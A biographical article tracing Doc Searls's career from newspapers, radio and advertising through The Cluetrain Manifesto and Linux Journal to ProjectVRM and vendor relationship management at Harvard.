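# Doc Searls: a career from radio and advertising to The Cluetrain Manifesto, Linux Journal and ProjectVRM

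## Newspapers, radio and advertising, 1970 to 1998

David "Doc" Searls (born 29 July 1947) is an American writer on technology and markets. With three others he wrote *The Cluetrain Manifesto*, which appeared as a website in 1999 and then as a book, about how the internet changes business. He also edited *Linux Journal*, a magazine about the free operating system Linux, and founded Harvard's ProjectVRM, which promotes tools that let customers manage their dealings with companies. The Ostrom Workshop's profile *Doc Searls* calls him an "oft-quoted opponent of uninvited tracking of people online". He reached that position from inside the trade he criticises, where he spent about twenty years writing advertising copy and advising technology companies on how to sell.

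Before that he worked in newspapers and radio. Most of what is known about those years comes from two long accounts by Searls himself. *Making Waves* is an essay he published in January 1984 in The Sun, a small North Carolina literary magazine. *Doc Searls* is an interview he gave in March 2013 for Riptide, an oral history of journalism and digital technology. The two accounts agree on the outline. The essay is usually more reliable on dates, though it contains at least one clear error.

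### New Jersey

Searls earned a degree in philosophy from Guilford College in North Carolina in 1969 and went to work for a chain of suburban newspapers in New Jersey. He reported, photographed accidents and ball games, and ran the chain's local paper in West Milford. The papers still used letterpress printing, with separate groups of workers casting lines of type from molten metal, casting the plates for whole pages and running the presses. These groups went on strike at different times, and Searls and his colleagues filled in for the strikers. He remembers the work with pleasure in the Riptide interview, but in 1984 he described his job more drily as editing a few pages of local trivia wrapped around an enormous advertising sheet.

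One of his articles described some 500 people, most of them unemployed, who lived in 44 dilapidated houses around disused iron mines. Because of it, a local anti-poverty organisation, a remnant of Lyndon Johnson's Great Society programmes, hired him as a community organiser. Searls decided that the community needed a radio station. "Not food. Not jobs. Not housing," he wrote in The Sun, with some embarrassment. He first planned to use the community's electrical wires as the antenna. He wrote to Lorenzo Milam for advice, who had helped to found several community stations on the West Coast and had written a handbook on starting them. Milam replied that a wired circuit for 500 people would inspire nobody and told him to plan a real station.

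Searls formed a non-profit corporation, found a free channel, collected used equipment from commercial stations and chose a mountaintop for the transmitter. The organisation's board then declared the project ludicrous, moved him to a job he hated and fired him from it.

He got into radio soon afterwards by selling advertising for a country music station elsewhere in the state. It was the only radio job he could get, and it let him talk into a microphone part of the time. He also read the news, and became good at rewording newspaper stories aloud as he read them when a deadline was close. Selling advertising troubled him. Milam's handbook describes commercial broadcasters as pimps and thieves, and Searls felt that he had joined them.

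### "Doctor Dave"

In 1974 Searls moved to North Carolina and sold airtime, first for a Top 40 station and then for WDBS in Durham. According to Duke University's *WDBS collection, 1949-1983*, WDBS began as a campus station that reached listeners through the university's electrical system. In 1971 it started broadcasting on FM, carrying commercials but making no profit. By his own account, Searls failed there as a salesman for a year before anyone cared.

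Searls filled the unsold airtime with jokes and advertisements for things that did not exist. George Graham, the station's programme director in 1971–72, recalls in *The WDBS Archive Project* that the staff had been making spots for imaginary products since about 1969, including one for a car part called the Wellington Raphelaytor. Searls added a character, who got his name when somebody at the station announced that "Doctor Dave" would be on in five minutes. The name stuck, and friends later shortened it to "Doc". In the Berkman Center's *Welcome Doc Searls, new Berkman Fellow*, an interview that marked the start of his Harvard fellowship, he calls "Doc" a "fossil remnant" of that persona.

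Doctor Dave also had a column in the station's programme guide. Searls wrote well over a hundred parodies of the "bicentennial minutes" that Shell Oil was running on television for the American bicentennial. Nobody paid him for this work, but he thought it helped WDBS more than his salesmanship had.

Searls was also interested in the technical side of radio. As a boy he spent a year as a novice "ham", an amateur licensed to transmit on shortwave, but failed the high-speed Morse code test for a permanent licence three times. He turned to listening, logging hundreds of distant stations and mailing them reception reports. Later he made a living for a while from transmitter site studies, which estimate how far a signal will carry from a given spot based on ground conductivity, antenna design and interference from other stations. He also charged $10 an hour to advise people who hoped to start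 their own stations, but all of those ventures failed.

### Hodskins, Simone and Searls

By about 1977 Searls was thirty and out of a job. WDBS was short of money, and the few newspapers within reach were not hiring. Two of his listeners, David Hodskins and Ray Simone, knew that he could write advertising copy and proposed that the three of them start an agency. They called it Hodskins, Simone and Searls, or HS&S. Hodskins ran the business. Simone handled the art and Searls the words, and the two shared the job of creative director.

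The sources disagree about when this happened. The reference entry *Searls, David 1947-* puts him in Durham radio from 1972 to 1975, in consulting until 1976 and at HS&S from 1976. The 1972 date contradicts his own statement that he came back to North Carolina in 1974. The 1975 date can at best mark the end of his paid work at the station, because he noted in an article listed in The Sun's *David Searls* that the bicentennial spots ran from autumn 1975 to 4 July 1976.

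The evidence for the founding of HS&S favours 1978 over 1976. Searls gives 1978 in the Riptide interview, as does his profile at CITS, a research centre at the University of California, Santa Barbara, though the profile probably relies on information he supplied. The 1976 date may reflect earlier freelance work. "I make most of my money from advertising," he wrote in December 1976, in an article that also appears in The Sun's *David Searls*. His 1984 essay also supports the later date. He recalls having a full-time job at a parapsychology foundation and writing copy part-time for an advertising agency when he wrote a parody of a parapsychology paper, which The Sun printed in February 1978. (The essay dates this to "mid-1971", which must be an error.) The science magazine *Omni*, which had not yet launched, paid him $500 to reprint the parody and $800 for a second piece. These sales led him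 to try to live as a freelance writer. He failed, and only then went into advertising full-time. *Omni* first appeared in October 1978, so he was probably not working full-time at HS&S until 1979 or later.

One of the firm's first clients was a large local radio station, which retained HS&S mainly for Searls's advice. He relearned statistics from the textbooks of a course he had failed in college, and worked out formulas to predict the station's audience from one ratings survey to the next. At the same time, he argued against judging listeners by ratings. The station paid for enough advice to fill books, by his account, but acted on it only by bringing back its morning traffic reports and using one of his slogans. The two companies stopped working together in July 1983.

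By then HS&S had moved towards computers and other high technology, with clients such as the North Carolina printer maker Datasouth. It opened an office in Silicon Valley in 1984. Searls followed in 1985, probably late in the year, since he was still signing letters from Carrboro, North Carolina, that summer or shortly before. The first Californian client was Racal-Vadic, which made modems for sending computer data over telephone lines. Searls also names Sun Microsystems, parts of Apple, Logitech, Symantec and Hitachi's semiconductor business as clients.

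He kept trying to write journalism on the side. *PC Week* and a few other computer magazines asked him for articles, then rejected what he sent. In the Riptide interview he blames their dependence on advertising, and calls them, for the most part, "outsourced house organs for their advertisers". He also concedes that he wanted to be irreverent and did not fit their style, which may be enough to explain the rejections.

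### Brand advertising and direct marketing

Searls's later campaign against online tracking depends on a distinction familiar to anyone in his trade. Brand advertising builds a company's reputation by showing everyone the same message, on billboards, in radio spots or on magazine pages. The advertiser chooses where to place the message and knows the audience only as a group, through circulation figures or ratings, which estimate from a sample how many people are listening.

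Direct marketing uses data about identified individuals to sell to them. In its older form, a company bought a list of names and addresses, mailed each person an offer, and used the replies to decide whom to write to next. Online tracking applies the same method with far more data. Software records what a person reads, searches for and buys, and advertisers pay to reach that person on whatever site they visit next.

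In a 1985 letter in The Sun's *Correspondence*, Searls reported that HS&S had placed a two-page colour advertisement in twenty trade magazines early that year. He said it cost the client a couple of hundred thousand dollars and brought in orders worth many millions, all directly attributable to the advertisement. The client could measure the result, as direct marketers like to do, but every reader saw the same two pages, and the campaign needed no information about individual readers. Decades later, Searls objected to tracking because it collected personal data, but he did not object to this older kind of advertising. When his *Cluetrain* co-author David Weinberger listed Searls's essays on the subject in *Doc Searls' "The Adblock War" series* (2015), the first was "Separating advertising's wheat and chaff".

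### From advertising to public relations

The 1985 letter also shows that Searls was already losing faith in advertising for anyone without a large budget. When Sy Safransky, the editor of *The Sun*, asked how the magazine might find more readers, Searls answered that it needed public relations, which means getting other people to talk and write about a client without paying for the space. He wrote that advertising had seemed "almost a crap shoot" until HS&S had clients for whom price was no obstacle. He thought it worked best with enormous sums behind it, and compared it to a superpower's bombing and public relations to a Trojan horse. For some clients, he wrote, a few words in the right ears or an article in the right publication had achieved far more than the same money spent on advertisements. He gave figures for the advertising campaign but none for the public relations work, so the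 comparison is a practitioner's impression.

Searls himself moved to the public relations side of HS&S, and he has given different reasons for it. He told the Berkman Center that one was his interest in the internet, and that he had come to believe markets were changing "from targets for messages to habitats for business". That may well have reinforced his choice, but the letter to Safransky shows that he preferred public relations years before the internet was open to commerce. In the Riptide interview he says instead that almost none of the people in charge of advertising and public relations at client companies had any power, and that he wanted to talk to chief executives and heads of computing.

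Searls spun the Searls Group off from HS&S to take over the marketing side of the public relations work, then turned it into a consultancy for senior managers. *Searls, David 1947-*, a reference entry, dates the group to 1978, which seems unlikely because HS&S was itself founded that year. The more usual date is the early 1990s. HS&S went back to being purely an advertising agency. Searls stayed on its board but took little part in running it, and the two firms sent each other business. By the late 1990s, he and a few other marketing consultants were frustrated by what companies were doing with the internet, which led to *Cluetrain*.

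In 1998 the French advertising group Publicis, then expanding quickly in the United States, bought HS&S. Adweek's *Publicis Buys Its Way West* does not mention HS&S, but it reported that Publicis had acquired the much better-known San Francisco agency Hal Riney & Partners for an estimated $90 million, which gave it a strong presence on the West Coast. PR News's *From the Top* provides outside support for the HS&S sale. It lists David Hodskins among the group's American managers, as chief operating officer of Publicis-Technology in San Francisco, at the end of an interview with another Publicis executive.

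HS&S was a successful specialist firm, judging by the client list Searls gives and the senior post Hodskins later held in Publicis's technology business. Its size and importance are harder to establish, and the claim that it led its field rests on Searls's word. In the Riptide interview he places it at or near the top of Silicon Valley's high-technology agencies, and CITS has a milder version of the same claim, but neither gives billings, staff numbers or a ranking.

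## The Cluetrain Manifesto and the Linux Journal years

Christopher Locke, a writer in Boulder, Colorado, was one of the frustrated consultants. He had worked for IBM and MCI, and he sent out an irregular email newsletter called *Entropy Gradient Reversals*. Searls got to know him at a retreat in Pennsylvania in August 1996, and over the next two years they phoned each other every few days to complain about the technology business. Locke was having similar conversations with David Weinberger, a Boston marketing consultant whom Searls knew only from his National Public Radio commentaries. Late in 1998, Locke brought the three of them together.

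Searls told Riptide that he and his Cluetrain co-authors were alarmed to see the big money going into copies of the offline world, such as online shopping malls that a customer could enter only through one company. They thought this was silly, because the internet already let anybody reach anybody else at almost no cost.

All three made their money advising companies, mostly on marketing, and they compared stories about clients. Searls said he chose his clients on the principle that markets are conversations and conversation is fire, so marketing should be arson. If a company did not want a fire, he said, it could find somebody else to write its press releases. One of the others suggested putting something online to test the idea. Locke then recruited Rick Levine, a web developer at Sun Microsystems who also lived in Boulder, to make the website work.

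The four did not meet as a group until they had a book contract. They called their text a manifesto, as Marx had, and wrote 95 theses, as Luther had, because both forms had worked. The name came from a Silicon Valley joke about a failing company: "the clue train stopped there four times a day for ten years", and nobody ever took delivery. In *Cluetrain at Fifteen*, an interview from 2000 that Linux Journal published in 2014, Searls credits the joke to a colleague, Tony Wessels, who does not remember making it. Searls found that the domain name was available and bought it for $75.

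Searls has given both March and April 1999 as the date the site went up. March is more likely, because Weinberger (1999) recommended the site in *Webby Collaboration*, a column dated 1 April.

Locke and Weinberger announced the site in their newsletters, and a reader sent the address to Thomas Petzinger, a columnist at The Wall Street Journal. Petzinger called the manifesto "pretentious, strident and absolutely brilliant" in his column on the front page of the paper's Marketplace section. Searls remembers his email going from about 15 messages a day to hundreds. Perseus Books signed the four authors, who finished the manuscript at the end of August. The book came out in January 2000, and Business Week put it in the top ten of its best-sellers for the year.

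### What the manifesto argues

Searls contributed the first of Cluetrain's *95 Theses*, "Markets are conversations". He had been using the line for years, and traces it to the mid-1980s, when he showed a paper he had written for Motorola to Reese Jones, the founder of a computer networking company. Jones told him he was wrong, and that all human interaction grows out of conversation between two people. Searls was tired of describing markets as battlefields, and thought conversation was a better metaphor. He says audiences forgot the line within minutes until his co-authors tied it to a cause and gave it a ruder tone.

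He meant it as both history and metaphor. For thousands of years a market was a place where buyers and sellers met and talked, and a weaver whose cloth fell apart soon got a bad reputation. Industry put a long distribution chain between the two sides. In the 2000 interview Searls argues that business people have since come to think of all business as shipping. They "deliver" messages, "add value" along a chain, call stories and songs "content", as if they were freight, and treat the customer as a "consumer" waiting at the far end.

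*The Cluetrain Manifesto* argued that the internet was undoing this. People online could ask each other which products worked, and got better answers than sellers gave them. Companies therefore lost control of what the public knew about them, and their mission statements and brochures began to sound false beside ordinary conversation. The book concluded that companies had to let their employees speak to customers in their own voices, or lose those customers to competitors who did.

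The last step is the weakest, because people can laugh at a company's advertisements and still buy its products, particularly if they are cheap or hard to replace. The theses offer no evidence for this step, and one of them, "We are immune to advertising", looks wrong in hindsight. In 2013 Searls told Riptide that advertising based on tracking supported both Google and Facebook.

The seventh thesis, "Hyperlinks subvert hierarchy", is Weinberger's. A link on a web page can lead to any other page without anyone's permission, and he thought email and internal company websites were connecting employees in the same way. In the book he imagines a sales representative whose customer has a technical problem that the local support person cannot solve. The representative ignores the official channels, emails a support person in another region, a product manager and a helpful engineer, and solves the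 problem without telling anyone in charge. Weinberger argues that in such a company, a worker's effectiveness depends more on whom they can call on than on the organisation chart. He admits he does not know how a company could pay people fairly on that basis.

A statement by Locke appeared above the theses, and Searls considers it the most important part of the site. It begins, "We are not seats or eyeballs or end users or consumers." ("Eyeballs" was the web industry's word for an audience.) Locke then writes that "we are human beings" whose reach exceeds the companies' grasp, and tells the companies to deal with it. Searls says the other authors built the manifesto around these lines after seeing them. But Locke had made them as an image, so readers could not copy and paste them and quoted the first thesis instead. Searls regrets that. He told Riptide that the claim about reach was still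 untrue in 2013, and that he had been trying to make it true ever since.

### Who wrote it

Searls is probably the author most often associated with the slogan, but he says Locke and Weinberger wrote most of the manifesto, including most of the theses. He considers the first ten or fifteen theses important and calls most of the others "packing material".

The chapter list in *The Cluetrain Manifesto* by Levine, Locke and colleagues (1999) supports his account. Weinberger wrote or co-wrote four of the seven chapters, Locke three, and Levine one. Searls co-wrote one, "Markets Are Conversations", with Weinberger.

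### Praise, mockery and marketing

Even Petzinger, who was hardly neutral by then because he had written the book's foreword, acknowledged that some readers found the manifesto smug. MIT Technology Review's *Manifestly Clueless* (2000) was harsher. Its reviewer, who edited an industry website, had found the theses useful and had gone back over his or her own writing for corporate jargon. But the reviewer thought the theses came down to a handful of ideas and that "the rest is attitude", which became suffocating over a whole book. The reviewer advised readers to skip the book, read the website twice and then visit Gluetrain, a parody. Searls later conceded much of this in his remark about packing material. He also enjoyed the parody, and said it had nearly killed him.

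In February 2002 PC Magazine columnist John C. Dvorak attacked the manifesto's following in "Cult of the Cluetrain Manifesto". He dismissed it as "lunatic fringe dingbat thinking" left over from the internet boom. He also criticised bloggers, many of whom admired Cluetrain. In a passage Weinberger quoted on *Joho the Blog* (2002), Dvorak wrote that their constant praise for one another enforced "the worst kind of conformist behavior", and that he had never seen one blog criticise another.

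Weinberger replied that Dvorak's whole argument was "Isn't this dumb?" He admitted that bloggers tended to look for what was good in each other's writing, but said that Dvorak would have found plenty of criticism if he had read more blogs. A few days later he added that praise was generally the better choice, because people often use criticism to shut others out of a conversation. This was a fair answer about blogging, but it did not address the charge that Cluetrain's view of the internet was naive. About ten years after the launch, Weinberger partly accepted that charge. In a passage quoted in *Exaggeration as a feature, not a bug*, he described the book's tone as "moderately obnoxious" and said that it treated being on the web as rebellion, when the web had since become mainstream.

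Searls was more bothered by the manifesto's admirers in marketing. He told Riptide that they turned "markets are conversations" into "marketing is a conversation" and then talked mostly among themselves. He had wanted to side with customers against his old profession. He says he fully understood this only when Jakob Nielsen, a website usability expert, pointed out that the authors had defected from marketing and were addressing it from the customers' position.

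The marketers had some excuse, because dozens of the theses tell companies how to behave, with advice to get a sense of humour, drop the jargon, join a community and talk to their markets directly. Searls gave similar advice in the 2000 interview. He said a chief marketing officer should have at least ten customers' email addresses, start discussion groups about the company's products and get everyone in the company talking to customers. A marketing manager could do all of this without losing the job. The marketers left out the part about power in Locke's statement, which they could not copy and paste.

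Others read the manifesto as an attack on business. When the interviewer mentioned that trade protesters in Seattle and Washington had used it as a rallying cry, Searls said he disliked the idea. He insisted that Cluetrain was only "anti-clueless", not socialist or anti-corporate.

### New Clues

On 2 August 2014, after reading yet another article that credited Cluetrain with preparing the way for social media, Searls wrote to his co-authors that he wanted to publish a denial. Weinberger asked whether anyone was ready for a new manifesto, and a few minutes later sent a first draft. Locke contributed a picture of a woman firing thumbs-up signs from a machine gun. Searls and Weinberger did the rest, and *New Clues* was published on the old Cluetrain site on 8 January 2015.

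*New Clues*, the sequel to *The Cluetrain Manifesto*, has 121 clues and was released free of copyright. The 1999 manifesto mocked companies that did not understand the internet, while *New Clues* mainly warned that companies that understood it very well were taking it over. People were moving from the open web to phone apps and to services such as Facebook, where one company sets the rules. *New Clues* also returned to the subject of marketing, under the heading "Marketing still makes it harder to talk", and repeated that markets are conversations.

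Searls explained the project in Linux Journal's *Resurrecting the Armadillo*, named after the flattened animal pictured on the original site. He wrote that Cluetrain's main mission had been to show that the internet is more than its cables, its content and the companies that seem to run it. In 2000 he had described his purpose differently: "My goal was to burn down Marketing as Usual." The original theses contain both themes, but the emphasis on the internet itself is much stronger in 2015, after marketing had flourished online for fifteen years.

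Kent Anderson objected in The Scholarly Kitchen (2015), a publishing blog, that the first manifesto belonged to a time of innocence about the internet, before Facebook and the revelations about government surveillance. He thought it treated the internet almost as a religion, and that Searls and Weinberger missed in their update that the internet was "no longer sacred" to its users. He miscounted the clues as 112 and left Locke and Levine out of the original authorship. His criticism of the tone is reasonable, but Searls and Weinberger had noticed the loss of innocence. Two of the update's headings concern privacy, one "in an age of spies" and the other "in an age of weasels".

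*New Clues* had a much smaller effect than the original manifesto. Volunteers translated it into several languages, and the Gillmor Gang, a technology podcast, devoted an episode to it. A week after publication, Searls wrote that the buzz had already more or less passed, though he hoped people would keep using the work to think.

### Linux Journal and the case for open source

Some of Cluetrain's first supporters were open-source programmers. Eric Raymond, a well-known advocate for them, was one of the first to sign the manifesto and supplied a blurb for the book. Searls knew the open-source world through Linux Journal, which Phil Hughes had started in April 1994, the month after Linux 1.0 came out. Searls says he was involved in the founding but doesn't say how. He became a contributing editor in 1996, went full-time in 1998 by his own account, and was senior editor from 1999. He called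 the move a "defection" from marketing.

Open-source software has code that anyone may read, change and share under the terms of its licence. Linux, the operating system that Linus Torvalds started, is the best-known example. A company can use it without paying Torvalds or asking his permission, hire its own programmers to improve it, or sell machines and services that depend on it. No owner can withdraw it or force everyone to buy the next version.

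Searls specialised in explaining this to business people. His column, "Linux for Suits", ran until 2007, and "EOF" (programmers' shorthand for "end of file") then followed inside the back cover. In the 2000 interview he compared software to construction. Builders don't choose a timber company whose wood fits only its own tools, windows and roofing. They buy materials from many suppliers, who can make plenty of money. Linux was a building material, he argued, and like the internet it worked for everybody because nobody owned it. Microsoft could do well as the leading supplier of tools and prefabricated parts, but it could not own the whole trade.

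Searls thought reporters were wrong to present Linux as the latest challenger in a war against Microsoft. Most companies that adopted Linux ran it alongside their Microsoft systems, and it did more damage to older versions of Unix, the family of operating systems on which it is modelled, than to Microsoft. "The logic is AND, not OR," he said. He knew how such stories came about because his advertising agency, HS&S, had planted them. When it promoted Sun's SPARC processors, it gave editors a fight between SPARC and a single rival, MIPS, and left out the other chips on the market.

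Searls was a strong supporter of Linux, but he acknowledged that only two of the fifty most popular websites had been running it when he last looked. He had expected shares in Linux companies to rise as internet shares had, and after the crash of 2000 he said he had been half right. He blamed the crash on investors who had confused the market for goods with what he called the market for companies. At a party in 1999 he had asked a young founder how sales were going. "Great!" the man answered. "We just closed our second round," meaning that investors had bought more of the company. Searls exempted Linux firms such as Red Hat from this criticism because, he said, they had sold real goods and services for years before offering shares to the public.

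Searls had called other computer magazines house organs for their advertisers, but Linux Journal also carried advertisements from the industry it covered, which made his position there somewhat uncomfortable. He argued that readers wanted the advertisements, that trade advertising at its best was another form of editorial content, and that the magazine would be less appealing without it.

His forecast that Linux would become ordinary infrastructure held up well. Rankin, the magazine's technical editor, wrote in *Linux Journal Ceases Publication* (2019) that Linux and free software had beaten the technology giants about a decade earlier, but that new giants had since taken their place and the Linux community was letting them win. Searls had expected open software to produce a world that worked for everybody and "not just for certain large suppliers". It had not done so, and his own writing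 moved towards that problem. In an October 2005 column, "The World Live Web", he described a web of "time and people" growing beside the older web of sites, and in March 2006 he wrote the article that named the intention economy.

### Two closures

By late 2017 the magazine had "run out of money, and options along with it" (Linux Journal, 2017). It had no rich parent company, and on 1 December it announced that it was closing. A month later it was rescued by London Trust Media, which owned the privacy service Private Internet Access. The publisher, Carlie Fairchild, announced the rescue in Linux Journal's *Happy New Year* and listed Searls among those staying on. Searls hoped to use the magazine to test advertising that supported publishers without tracking readers. A January statement from Private Internet Access about a $25,000 fund for writers called him editor in chief.

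Regular issues resumed in March 2018, and Searls held the post for about nineteen months. His editorship ended on 7 August 2019, when the company announced that it had run out of operating funds and laid off all its staff. Rankin, who signed the farewell letter, wrote that the magazine had been improving but had not become healthy "fast enough" when it learned it would have to support itself. This suggests that the owner had stopped funding the magazine, although Rankin did not say so outright in the letter, nor did the company in its notice.

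On 22 September 2020, Linux Journal announced that it was back under a new owner, Slashdot Media. Searls did not return. That day, a former contributor wrote in *Linux Journal is back?* (2020) that none of the original staff was involved.

### The blog and FLOSS Weekly

Searls began blogging in the autumn of 1999 with help from Dave Winer, a software developer who created some of the early blogging tools. Riptide's biographical note says he started in October, while Searls recalled in 2000 that he had experimented with a Cluetrain "cluelog" from November to May before starting his own weblog. He liked that readers could answer him. When he complained on the blog about Facebook's advertisements in 2013, a reader asked why he did not block them. Searls replied that he usually did, but kept one browser unprotected to see what other people saw, and the reader answered that this made sense. He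 wanted newspapers to have this kind of exchange with their readers.

In 2005 his work for the magazine and his advocacy of open source won him a Google-O'Reilly Open Source Award as best communicator. After Linux Journal closed, he hosted FLOSS Weekly, a podcast about free and open-source software, from 2020 to 2023.

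## ProjectVRM at Harvard and The Intention Economy, 2004 to 2012

Searls came to his work on customers' independence through the problem of online identity. Every website had its own accounts and passwords, and people had no independent way to show a company who they were, or to prove one fact about themselves while keeping the rest private. Searls had been speaking about this since 2002 at Digital ID World, a trade conference. Phil Windley, a former chief information officer of Utah, heard his closing speech there in October 2004. In *DIDW 2004*, Windley (2004) reports that Searls described a market as having transactions at the bottom, conversations above them and relationships at the top. Other speakers had complained about "silos", closed company systems that do not work with one another. Searls replied that "the real silos are in our wallets", because customers cannot connect their relationships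 with different companies.

### The Identity Gang

On the last day of 2004, Searls brought specialists together on the Gillmor Gang podcast, which had nine participants in all. *More Identity on the Gillmor Gang* (Windley, 2005) describes a friendly start and an argumentative second half. Kim Cameron, Microsoft's identity architect, presented the first five of his seven "Laws of Identity". The others agreed that these favoured no particular vendor and that no identity system could succeed without Microsoft, though one guest doubted the company because of its record. The first law requires that users control and consent to the release of information about themselves, and the second that a system disclose as little as possible, for a limited use. Searls later adopted the laws as guidance for his Harvard project.

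Steve Gillmor, the host, called the guests the Identity Gang. Searls dates the group from this podcast, but Reed (2005), in *Internet Identity Workshop*, traces its conversations to Digital ID World a few months earlier. Both can be right if the podcast named discussions that had already begun.

The group met in person in early 2005 at PC Forum, a technology conference in Arizona. John Clippinger, a senior fellow at Harvard's Berkman Center for Internet & Society, offered the group the center as a "clubhouse", which at first meant a wiki and later also a mailing list. The group's meetings then grew into the Internet Identity Workshop, held in Berkeley on 26 and 27 October 2005. Searls usually names himself, Windley and Kaliya Hamlin (now Kaliya Young) as the three founders. In *Announcing the Internet Identity Workshop (IIW2005)*, Windley (2005) lists a fourth host, Drummond Reed. Participants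 paid $75 for a day of presentations and a day of open discussion. According to the list of recordings that Windley (2005) posted, Searls's session was on "The Rise of the Fully Empowered Customer", so he was already speaking about his later theme almost a year before he went to Harvard.

The workshop has outlasted most of the projects people brought to it. In the preface to a book from Manning, Windley counts 42 meetings. Mike Jones, who writes about identity standards on his blog self-issued, has missed only one since 2005. He considers OpenID Connect, which lets people use one account to sign in to many sites, one of the field's clear successes. But that account often belongs to a large company such as Google, which falls short of the independence Searls wanted.

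### From attention to intention

In March 2006 Searls wrote an article for Linux Journal while listening to the speakers at eTech, a technology conference whose theme was the "attention economy". He thought they were looking at markets from the seller's side. In *The Intention Economy*, he wrote that buyers "are the first source of money" and "come ready-made", so nobody needs advertising to create them. He proposed an economy in which buyers tell the market what they intend to buy and sellers compete for the sale.

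Searls supported this with a friend's Google campaign, which had shown ads about a hundred thousand times and drawn only a handful of clicks. The friend paid only for the clicks, which weakens the example. He granted that the cost of each wasted showing might be tolerably low, but insisted that it was real for both sides.

He also thought no single company could run the intention economy on its own platform, and that it would need open-source software and open standards, as the internet had. He did not mind companies having closed services as long as customers had alternatives. He called the idea provisional and said it might have "no traction at all".

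### The fellowship

Searls was a Berkman fellow from September 2006 to 2010. He was expected to visit regularly, hold meetings and involve students in his research. According to *State of the VRooM, 2014* (Searls, 2014), the center paid him "modest sums" early on and nothing after that. He made his living from speaking, writing and consulting, and some of his clients were companies whose products ProjectVRM listed.

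In the Berkman Center interview, he said that institutions lacked the technologies and protocols to deal with individuals "operating at full power". He wanted to work on those and to study the power of individuals through law, economics and sociology. He was also still troubled that Locke's line about reach and grasp had not come true. He reasoned that either the theory was wrong or the internet was necessary for it but not sufficient. He chose the second explanation and set out to provide what was missing.

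The Berkman Center encouraged fellows to take on a project. At an orientation talk, the law professor Terry Fisher told them that the center tried to be neutral about what it studied, but that "we do look for effects". Searls therefore put development before research. He started what became ProjectVRM with other volunteers and a law student, Doug Kochelek, who helped set up the wiki, blog and mailing list.

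### CRM and its counterpart

Customer relationship management, or CRM, is how companies record, sort and handle customers. A CRM system might hold a person's purchases, complaints and telephone calls, and show staff what to offer next. Searls told the Berkman Center that all three words in the name were wrong, since a company that wanted to relate to customers would not try to "manage" them. He said the trouble was that "we put the full burden on just one side of the relationship", and he did not mainly blame bad companies. Companies had to build and pay for the whole connection, so they automated it and kept it cheap, and customers had to use whatever each company provided.

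Vendor relationship management, or VRM, would give customers their own tools for dealing with many companies. Searls's test case is a change of address. Someone who moves now has to tell the bank, the electricity company and every shop separately, in each one's format. With a VRM tool, they would change the address once in their own records, and the companies they had chosen would receive it.

Listics' 2007 post *Vendor Relationship Management* objected to Searls's phrase "customer entrapment" and described CRM as a huge corporation managing its marketing and products by aggregating data about its customers. If that is right, there may be no personal relationship for the customer to help manage. Searls would agree that none exists now, but he assumes that companies would want one if customers had the tools.

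Searls credits the term VRM, which people often attribute to him, to Mike Vizard, a technology journalist. Searls was on the Gillmor Gang podcast, describing his unnamed project as the customer's side of CRM, when Vizard suggested VRM. After a blogger, Carfi, wrote about the idea, Searls left a comment to make sure Vizard got the credit, and placed the podcast "back in September, I think". The endnotes to his book *The Intention Economy* date it to October 2006. The comment is the earlier record, but he was plainly guessing at the month. Companies already used the phrase for managing their own suppliers, and Searls never much liked the word "vendor", but the name remained in use.

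### Renting a car in Park City

Searls's usual example is a skier who needs a car in Park City, Utah, from 20 to 25 March. The skier writes a single request for a four-wheel-drive SUV on those dates, with no prepaid fuel and no insurance, and lists memberships in the Avis, Budget and Hertz loyalty clubs. The skier's software sends the request to the whole rental market. Any company with a suitable car answers with an offer, and the skier chooses among them. Searls and his colleagues later called this "intentcasting".

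The announcement of a talk he gave at the Berkman Center (2009) adds that customers should not have to go through "a controlling intermediary" or reveal unnecessary personal information. To make an offer, a rental company needs to know the place, the dates and the kind of car. It may also want proof of club membership, which suitable identity software could provide without revealing the customer's name. Only the company that gets the business needs the driver's name, licence and payment details. IBM, Novell and a smaller firm, Parity Communications, contributed code to an open-source project for this kind of identity software, which the Berkman Center's *In the News* calls Project Higgins. Searls wrote that its developers had used his car-rental case as a model.

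With tracking and targeted advertising, the same skier looks up snow reports and hotels, and software on those sites records the visits. Advertising companies infer that a trip is likely, and rental firms pay to show advertisements in that browser. The skier still has to visit each firm's site, type in the dates again and accept its terms, and nobody has asked about fuel or insurance. The advertisements may continue for weeks after the trip, because the companies can only guess whether the purchase is over. In his Riptide interview, Searls compared this to a shop that plants something on a departing customer's body, follows them down the street and sends them messages later.

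Travel websites already let the skier compare many firms with one search, which makes the old way less laborious than Searls suggests. In *The Customer as a God*, Searls (2012) answers that Travelocity and Priceline are silos that combine the silos of hotels, airlines and car-rental companies. These sites decide what a customer can ask for and which sellers appear, and the customer cannot take the same request elsewhere.

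### Free and captive customers

ProjectVRM's founding thesis, set out on its About page, is that free customers are worth more than captive ones, both to themselves and to the market. A captive customer stays because leaving is difficult, perhaps because a company holds their data or loyalty points, while a free customer can leave at any time and deals with companies on terms both sides have accepted. *ProjectVRM*, the project's page at the Berkman Klein Center (the center's later name), adds that many market problems "can only be solved from the customer side".

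The benefit to companies is much less obvious than the benefit to customers, since lock-in brings companies steady income, and the volunteers treated the company benefit as an assumption they had to test. *Research*, a page on ProjectVRM's wiki, outlines a possible experiment with two groups. One group would enter personal information into a vendor's tool, and the vendor could use the data. The other would enter it into a tool of their own, and nobody could share the data without their permission. The researchers would compare how willing people in each group were to take part, exchange information and recommend the tool to friends.

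This would show whether people disclose more when they are in control, but not whether companies earn more from them, which is the harder half of the thesis. The wiki also mentions a survey by ClarityRay, an advertising technology company, in which people who blocked advertisements tended to spend more online. But people who install blockers may spend more time on the internet or know more about it, and the wiki calls for a study that controls for this. Searls thinks farmers' markets and main streets proved the thesis long ago in the physical world. In ProjectVRM's *MyTerms Mojo*, a page of blog posts from 2026, he concedes that nobody has yet proved it in the digital world.

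### What the project produced

Searls expected results within a year, and then within the four years of his fellowship, and has called both expectations mistakes. In 2007 the project attracted a lot of publicity before it had working software, which made it easy for commentators to assume the idea could not work. Searls and the volunteers became quieter after that. They held their first workshop at Harvard Law School in July 2008 and others in the following years, and met regularly at the Internet Identity Workshop.

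Two of the project's tools came out of Searls's old interest in radio. ListenLog, an idea of Keith Hopper at National Public Radio, recorded what a person listened to and left the listener in control of the record. It ran inside the Public Radio Player, an iPhone app that people had downloaded more than two million times, although that figure doesn't show how many turned the log on.

EmanciPay, a more ambitious project, was meant to let people pay any amount, at any time, for things they could get free, beginning with public radio. Money would go into an escrow account for the station to collect, and the listener would not have to become a member. Developers at MIT worked on a button that let a site show it was open to the user's own terms. Searls made test payments to several stations with a prototype. He applied twice without success to the Knight News Challenge, a funding competition for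 journalism projects, requesting $325,000 the second time. EmanciPay did not become a working payment system for the public.

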